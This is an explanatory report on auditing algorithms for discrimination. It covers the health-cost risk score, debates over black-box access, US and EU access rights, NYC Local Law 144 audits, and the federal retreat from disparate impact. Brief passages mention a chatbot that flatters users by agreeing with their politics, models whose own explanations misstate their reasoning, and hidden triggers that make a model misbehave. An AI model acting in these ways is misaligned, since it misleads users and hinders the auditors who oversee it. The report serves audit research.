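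The researchers then compared costs among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Many things could explain this, including poor transport to clinics, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the reason, cost was the wrong stand-in for illness, because a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how sick Black patients were.

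Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic illness. Both models found many of the patients with high costs, though the illness model did somewhat worse. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

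The records also showed that doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

The team contacted the manufacturer after finishing the analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. The company and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. They planned to work towards including such changes in a later version.

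### Why queries could not have found the cause

An auditor who tested this software by changing the race of invented patients would find no bias, because race was not an input. Two patients with identical insurance claims would get identical scores.

A tester might notice that higher past spending raised the score. For example, a patient with five illnesses and $10,000 in bills might score higher than one with the same illnesses and $8,200 in bills. This could seem reasonable, since higher bills may mean more severe illness. To see the problem, the tester would have to know that real Black patients more often resembled the second patient, and that they were no healthier than white patients with larger bills. The tester would need the hospital's records to learn this, because the software's answers didn't include it.

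An outsider could have guessed that the target was cost, because the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. But that guess would not have shown that the scores understated Black patients' health needs, or by how much.

The study did not depend on federal data on race because it could use the files of a hospital that recorded race, which many health plans do not. The findings first came from that hospital alone, and only the manufacturer could confirm them on a national scale.

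### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need two kinds of access beyond black-box access. White-box access means full access to a model's workings, including the ability to retrain it. They use "outside-the-box access" for information about the model's development and use, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

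They make five criticisms of relying on queries:

- There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures.
- Auditors cannot test a system's parts separately, for instance to find out whether a safe answer comes from the model or from a filter added afterwards.
- The choice of questions can mislead. A system may pass simple discrimination tests even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers without fixing the flaw.
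- Explanations based on queries are often wrong, and language models' own accounts of their decisions may not match how they reached them.
- Queries give little help with repairing a problem.

One of their examples is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect conversations in which it did or did not flatter the user. With white-box access, the auditor can also train classifiers to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If none of them can, the model is much less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's views. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a hiring model infers sex from a résumé without a name. A successful prediction would show that the model contains this information, but not that it uses the information to make decisions.

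Ferrara proposes a related test of the reasons behind decisions. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's result, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even when their selection rates match.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She thinks auditors should decide whether a system harms people and engineers should find and fix the cause, and that an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. She also thinks that explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense, and that how a system reaches its decisions does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

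This disagreement is partly about words. Companies, or the regulators who compel them, give O'Neil all the historical data they can, so she sees how the system treated actual people instead of relying on invented inputs. This is much more access than the ability to send queries, and it avoids the guesswork that Casper and colleagues criticize, at least for the kinds of people who appear in the records. Independent researchers who don't have such data still face that problem.

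The health-cost study supports both sides. Obermeyer and colleagues established the disparity by comparing scores with patients' health, without examining the model's inner workings. But to explain it, they needed to know what the model was built to predict, and that explanation pointed to the change that reduced the disparity by 84%.

The law also gives auditors a reason to look for causes, since a disparate-impact case can depend on whether a less exclusionary test would work about as well. Obermeyer and colleagues searched for such an alternative when they experimented with different targets. An auditor cannot run such an experiment with queries alone, because it requires inputs and outcomes for real people.

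For research on discrimination, the case for outside-the-box access is stronger than for white-box access. Many of Casper and colleagues' arguments for white-box access concern rare and dangerous failures, such as hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Discrimination usually appears as a pattern across many ordinary decisions, which good records can reveal. White-box access is more useful for testing whether a model relies on sex or race in hidden ways.

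### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have several reasons to refuse deeper access. An auditor could leak the model, which could allow others to misuse it or give competitors the results of expensive work. Northpointe cited its proprietary interest when it withheld the COMPAS calculations. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021 over a draft of its AI law, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and suspect that some developers want to avoid embarrassment or legal liability.

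Casper and colleagues think safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that companies already accept from their own employees. Auditors could test the model on the company's servers without being able to copy it, or they could develop tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. For unrestricted access, auditors could work at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could require auditors to keep information confidential, as they do for financial auditors.

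These proposals are plausible but incomplete. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that partial information is sometimes enough to reconstruct a model, and that making remote access both flexible and secure remains an open problem. They also doubt whether companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality as firmly as their own staff without new legal rules. These problems matter less for many bias audits, because an employer can release decisions, outcomes and a description of what the model predicts without releasing the model itself.

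Privacy is a bigger obstacle for those records because they describe real people. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' data, so they released their code and an artificial dataset with similar properties. Other researchers can use these to check the method, but they cannot confirm the result without the real records. ProPublica's court data were public, which is why an outsider could find the mistake in them.

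Companies can adopt all these safeguards and still refuse access. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside testers of the most advanced AI systems often get only black-box access, and that developers decide whether to grant even that.

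## Who can demand access to a deployed system, and where has it been cut?

Most independent auditors have no legal right to examine a private company's automated system. Regulators can demand records during an investigation, and people who sue can demand evidence from the other side. A researcher, journalist or civil-rights group has to ask the owner for permission, test whatever part of the system is public, or request records if a public agency runs the system.

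Records requests have limits too. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so an agency that buys its software can often withhold documents about how the software works. If the vendor never shared its test results with the agency, the agency may have none to release.

### Testing without permission

An auditor can test a hiring website by creating fictitious job seekers and comparing how the site ranks them. The site's terms of service usually forbid false accounts and scraping (automated data collection). For years, researchers feared that breaking those terms was a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who enters a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and some prosecutors and courts had read the second phrase to cover breaches of a website's rules.

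A group of academics challenged that reading in 2016. Two of them, the computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring sites to test for discrimination. In March 2020, a federal district court in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. It dismissed the case because the planned research was not a crime. The decision did not bind other courts.

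The Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide in June 2021. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. This protects an auditor who reads pages that are open to everyone. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can put information off limits, or whether a contract can too. Protection is less certain for an auditor who logs in under a false name or continues after the site has blocked her.

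In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough for a federal charge. This policy helps researchers who audit those sites, but the department can change it without Congress.

Companies can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not violated the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Companies have also sued research groups. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group published reports on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, calling it an attempt to punish the group for its speech, but the group had spent eight months defending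 itself.

A platform can also close an auditor's account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were donating records of the political adverts they saw. Someone testing a hiring site today is more likely to face a closed account or a civil claim than prosecution.

### Access that platforms withdrew

Social media companies once gave outsiders a good deal of data voluntarily, so they could also withdraw it. Meta's CrowdTangle let researchers and newsrooms follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram until Meta closed it on 14 August 2024. Academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most commercial news organisations cannot, so journalists lost more access than universities did.

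Twitter had let approved academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In February 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership, it announced the end of free access, and the packages it offered large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month. That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers, who reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. The survey documents real losses, but researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so it cannot show what share of all projects suffered.

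Neither tool gave researchers the decisions of an employer or lender, so losing the tools mainly affects research on the platforms themselves and on software trained on their posts. In 2019, for example, Maarten Sap and colleagues used collections of tweets to show that models trained to detect abusive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Researchers can still reanalyse the old tweets, but testing a current system on current language now costs far more.

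### What federal agencies still disclose

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. An executive order introduced the inventories in 2020, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made them a legal requirement for five years. That requirement will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The inventories published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

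Researchers can use an inventory to learn that a system exists and which agency to ask for records, but they cannot use it to test the system. The inventory's completeness also depends on what agencies report. New York City's list of algorithmic tools has the same weakness because the city relies on its agencies to report what they use, according to City & State (2026).

The federal inventories have continued since 2025, but the rules for the systems in them have changed. In March 2024 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to assess whether AI that affected people's rights produced disparities between groups, to reduce any discrimination they found and to consult the people affected. In April 2025 OMB replaced those instructions with new ones that create a single category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant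 effects.

Agencies must still test such systems before use, assess their effects on civil rights, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply. But the instructions no longer specifically require agencies to measure and reduce disparities between groups. An agency may still do so, but if it does not, a researcher who requests the test files will find no comparison by race or sex.

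The table separates what researchers lost from what they never had.

| Access | Earlier position | Position in December 2026 | Was anything lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdTangle | Open to many researchers and newsrooms | Closed since August 2024; replacement by application | Yes, especially for journalists |
| X's data interface | Free for approved academics | Paid since 2023 | Yes, for researchers who cannot pay |
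| Federal AI inventories | Public and yearly | Still required | The duty remains |
| Federal tests for disparities between groups | Specifically required from 2024 | No specific requirement since April 2025 | The requirement, though agencies did not have to publish full results |
| A private employer's or lender's decision records | No general right for researchers | No general right for researchers | No, because the right never existed |

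Research on hiring and lending algorithms mostly falls in the last row. Even if every tool and rule lost since 2023 were restored, an outside researcher still could not demand an employer's screening records.

### New York City makes employers hire an auditor

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, does not give outsiders access to the automated hiring tools it covers. Employers must pay for a yearly audit, post a summary of it, and tell applicants that they use the tool. The auditor cannot require the employer or the vendor to provide anything.

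Most employers rent their tools from vendors. The city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere, so it put the duty on employers, although neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect how the tools work. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out data from particular periods if the summary discloses the omission.

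The calculation can miss how employers use a tool. If the tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the audit measures the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, giving an impact ratio of 1, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 15 men and 5 women. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, and the posted summary does not have to include it.

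Local Law 144 does not require any particular result, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5. The employer could still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

### Why most employers posted nothing

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, as job seekers would. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers about anything the search might have missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for applicants. Of the 267 with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted the notice.

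This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because city rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers can use the same software but have different duties. Each employer decides whether its own use meets the test, and nobody outside can check. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

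An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law does not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." The students might also have missed notices that were only emailed to applicants, because they did not apply for jobs. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

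Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because an audit that reports a low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case much more expensive than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

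Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined in posted audits were below 0.8, yet auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. If employers post good results and withhold bad ones, the public record will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The auditors' claim is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with employers' incentive to withhold bad results.

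### What the posted audits contain

The larger collection in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring. The team searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

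At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparing men with women overall.

Missing demographic data could change many of these results. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several there were far more of them than applicants with known details. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group passed, *n* applied and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between:

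*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women who were rejected, the women's rate would be 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If all 50 were women who passed, their rate would be 56% and the ratio would be 1.12.

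With this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, an employer that posts a ratio of 0.9 often hasn't shown that its tool meets the four-fifths rule.

The audits may not show how a tool treats applicants to the employer that posts them, either. About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers and many kinds of job. Suppose one employer's tool passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor adds records from other employers, where the tool passed 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the ratio rises to 0.94. Every employer in the pool could post the 0.94. Dunham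 (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of the same problem, in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race in particular roles.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number generator. An audit of random scores should find no large gap between groups, however the tool treats real people.

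Researchers also struggled to follow tools over time. In 62% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job the employer used the tool for. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a matching report in 2024, although the law requires an audit every year. The city keeps no central collection of audits. The researchers recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcement agency and keep old ones public in a machine-readable format. That would make the existing audits much easier to study, but it would not fill in missing data or reveal audits that employers did not post.

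### Did the city enforce the law?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

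DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the list of 32 companies came from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the institutions behind the two collections of audits. The regulator therefore depended on independent researchers to find companies to check. Every company on the list had posted something, so the review could not reveal anything about companies that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the most frequent auditors under the law, so they have a commercial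 interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because its complaint system lost most of the test calls. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it did not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

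The department has changed since then. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, had been in office for ten months by November 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. He can also issue subpoenas. These resources could help the city find employers that ignore the law, but employers would still make the initial decision about whether the law covers their tools, unless the department rewrites its definition.

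### The EU gives some researchers a right

Unlike any US law, the European Union's Digital Services Act lets qualified researchers obtain data from a company that does not want to share them. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 sets out the procedure for data that are not public.

1. A researcher at a research organisation proposes a project on a "systemic risk" in the EU, which can include discrimination. She must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and promise to publish her results free of charge.
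2. She applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in her own country or in the one where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country decides whether she qualifies and whether the project needs the data. If so, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so only because it lacks the data, or because sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request.
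5. The coordinator decides within another 15 days, and the platform must provide whatever the final request specifies.

The Act took full effect in February 2024, but researchers could not use this procedure until there were detailed rules for it. The European Commission adopted them in July 2025 as a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and researchers could apply from 29 October 2025. The rules created a common online portal and require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. They also give the coordinator 80 working days to decide on an application, so a researcher may wait about four months before the platform receives a request.

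Article 40 has a second, simpler route for publicly visible data, such as public posts. Researchers can ask the platform directly, and non-profit groups qualify as well as universities. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing this access. X's terms forbade eligible researchers to scrape public data, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other breaches concerned its paid "verified" badges and its archive of adverts. X challenged the decision in court in February 2026. The case is good evidence that the EU will penalise a platform for restricting researchers' access to public data, but it did not test the harder procedure for internal data.

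For discrimination research, the Act is most useful where a platform distributes opportunities. LinkedIn is large enough to be covered, so a researcher studying a risk in Europe could ask for records of which users it showed a job advert to. The right does not cover a bank's credit model or the software an employer uses to rank applicants. It also does not require platforms to collect users' race, so researchers may still need a proxy method.

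### The AI Act gives regulators access, not researchers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes hiring tools and credit scoring as high-risk. One provision is meant to solve a problem that US auditors know well, the lack of demographic data. European data-protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

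The developer must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must then limit who can see the sensitive data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It may not share them with other parties. The exception therefore helps with internal audits but does not help independent researchers, and the developer must still find a source for the data. Sex is not on the list of sensitive data, so developers do not need the exception to compare men with women.

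The national authorities that enforce the Act can demand a system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They can demand source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also demand documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documents do not show whether a system discriminates. Researchers have none of these powers, but they will be able to consult a public register of most high-risk systems.

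Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and credit scoring. They also agreed to extend the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. On that timetable, companies could look for bias with better data well before regulators could enforce the rules for high-risk systems.

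### Colorado and other states

Colorado passed the broadest US law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users would also have had to write impact assessments that the state's attorney general could demand. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026. Colorado then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

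The replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and focuses on notifying people about automated decisions and giving them a human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from the technology to its results. For auditors, the change is mostly a retreat, because the assessments would have been a written record of whether a company had looked for discrimination. Researchers lost no existing access, though, because the old law would have given the assessments to the attorney general rather than to them, and no company ever had to write one.

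The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October. His office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duty to comply. Consumer groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for stronger rules.

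A lawsuit adds some uncertainty. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and Mills (2026) writes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended as a result. But Colorado has since repealed that law, and the draft rules keep the January date. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) also expected the new law to start on time in *A view from DC*. California's rules on automated decisions begin the same day, but only for businesses that the state's consumer privacy law covers.

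Other states have also chosen rules that do not require employers to publish audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compares the laws of Illinois and Connecticut with New York City's.

| Law | Starts | Main duty for an employer | Must it publish a bias audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Hire an auditor every year; notify applicants | Yes |
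| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Do not use AI that has a discriminatory effect; notify workers | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notify people; offer human review | No |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | 1 October 2027 | Notify applicants and workers | No |

Illinois has the strictest rule on results because it covers disparate impact, but the state has postponed the regulations that would specify what the notices must contain. In Connecticut, courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias in a discrimination case. That gives employers a reason to audit their tools, and perhaps to disclose a favourable audit in court, but no reason to show an unfavourable one to researchers.

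### Could Washington override these laws?

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws several times. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name in the executive order. An executive order cannot by itself cancel state laws, so they remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

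Two drafts from 2026 would do more. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress also had dozens of other AI bills before it (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

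How much auditors could lose depends on the wording of the federal override. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates employers that use hiring tools, not AI developers, so the House draft would probably leave it alone. Colorado's law is more exposed where it places duties on developers. A broader override that also covered the use of AI could end New York City's requirement to post audits, and with it the largest public source of bias results for hiring tools in use.

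## What does the federal retreat from disparate impact change?

No general federal law requires private employers or lenders to run bias audits, but many do because disparate-impact law has given them a reason to. If someone measures a gap between groups, a regulator can investigate it or a rejected applicant can sue over it, and the company then has to justify the practice that caused it. Auditing lets a company look for these gaps and fix them before anyone else finds them.

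Some of the best evidence that disparate-impact liability leads companies to test their practices comes from officials who object to that liability. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes that businesses spend millions of dollars a year checking whether neutral practices affect groups differently. It cites a declaration that one regulator's reading of a single statute can add more than $1 million to a company's yearly compliance costs. The declaration supported a lawsuit against the regulator, so the figure may be high. But counting the testing as a cost of liability assumes that companies would not have done it anyway.

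The EEOC's 1978 guidelines explicitly link a measured gap in hiring to a test of the selection procedure. If the procedure has an adverse impact, it counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, usually by showing that it predicts or measures what the job requires.

### Why intent is a poor fit for algorithms

Under disparate-treatment law, liability depends on why someone made a decision. In the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender discriminates only when a protected attribute is "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". A model doesn't consciously consider anything; its developers choose a target and some data, and training sets the weight of each feature. A gap can therefore appear without anyone intending it or knowing about it. For example, the developer of the health-cost algorithm chose to predict costs, and nothing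 in the study suggests that the developer meant to disadvantage Black patients.

Suppose a lender's model uses the default rate at each applicant's former college, and the lender could drop that feature.

| | Current model | Model without college data |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 70% | 69% |
| Black applicants approved | 50% | 62% |
| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 5.0% | 5.1% |

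The current model is lawful under an intent standard unless the lender chose the college data because of their connection with race. Under a disparate-impact standard, the lender would have to explain why it needs a feature that leads it to deny loans to so many Black applicants and lowers its default rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

An intent standard still covers some algorithmic discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a lender breaks the law if it picks a neutral feature because it expects the feature to correlate with race. A statistical gap can also be evidence of intent, and judges are experienced at recognizing false excuses. But proving intent usually requires emails, design documents or testimony, which outside auditors don't have. They can compare outcomes to show that a model treats groups differently, but this doesn't show why a developer built it that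 way.

Under an intent standard, a lender that discovers a gap in its model's outcomes and keeps the model is not liable for that alone. The Supreme Court held in 1979, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, that intent means acting "because of" an effect, not merely "in spite of" it. However, a report proving that the lender knew about the gap would still help a claimant's lawyer. Ignorance is a strong defence to a claim of intent but no defence to a disparate-impact claim, so moving to an intent standard removes a reason to test while leaving lenders with the risk that the results will be used against them.

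Rohit Chopra, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in 2020 that direct evidence of intent is hard to find and that the agency should use disparate-impact analysis against discriminatory algorithms. The current commissioners quote and reject his view in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

### The changes in order

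Since 2025, the federal changes on disparate impact have all been to regulations, guidance and enforcement, which agencies control. Congress has not amended any of the underlying statutes.

| Date | Step | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority | Enforcement policy | In force |
| 10 December 2025 | Justice Department drops disparate impact from its rules for recipients of its funds | Regulation | Final |
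| 14 January 2026 | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) moves to repeal its disparate-impact rule | Regulation | Still a proposal in mid-2026 |
| 22 April 2026 | CFPB removes disparate impact from Regulation B | Regulation | Effective 21 July 2026; two lawsuits |
| 9 and 12 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions on Title VII and ECOA | Legal advice | Does not bind courts |
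| 7 August 2026 | FTC stops bringing disparate-impact claims | Enforcement policy | In force |
| October 2026 | EEOC sends its plan to withdraw the 1978 hiring guidelines to the White House | Guidelines | Proposed |
| 28 October 2026 | EEOC rescinds its 2012 guidance on criminal records | Guidance | Effective immediately |

The executive order had effects well before any rule changed. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, which left those workers to sue on their own. Representative Bobby Scott, a Democrat, protested to the EEOC's chair that the agency had abandoned part of its statutory duty. The EEOC's enforcement plan now puts disparate treatment first, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

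Since its rule of December 2025, the Justice Department has needed evidence of intent to enforce Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Suppose a police force with a Justice Department grant buys software that sends far more patrols to Black neighbourhoods than the crime there justifies. Before the rule, the department could have acted on this disparate impact alone. Residents cannot bring that claim themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

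HUD's proposal to repeal its disparate-impact regulation would matter less, because it would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims.

The CFPB's change to Regulation B goes further because no Supreme Court decision protects disparate-impact claims under ECOA. Since 1977, the regulation had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice with a discriminatory effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The new text rejects that test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the regulation still forbids neutral criteria that a lender intentionally designs or applies as proxies for protected characteristics.

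The same rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers statements and images but no longer covers "acts or practices", so a lender's choice of where to advertise is not by itself a violation. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, expects more digital redlining as a result (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, 2026). An algorithm that shows loan offers mostly to white users would be harder to challenge under this provision.

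In Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), lawyers who welcome the rule expect the largest effects in credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover. For most of these loans, auditors already have to estimate race. For business loans, by contrast, large lenders will have to record owners' race and sex under Section 1071, but the agency that collects the data will no longer treat an unexplained gap in approvals as a violation unless it can show intent.

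In August 2024, the FTC accused Asbury Automotive, a group of car dealers, of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. A year later, before issuing its statement, it dropped the discrimination claim under ECOA. According to the FTC, the commissioners lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only with a disparate-impact theory, which the president had told them to avoid in the executive order.

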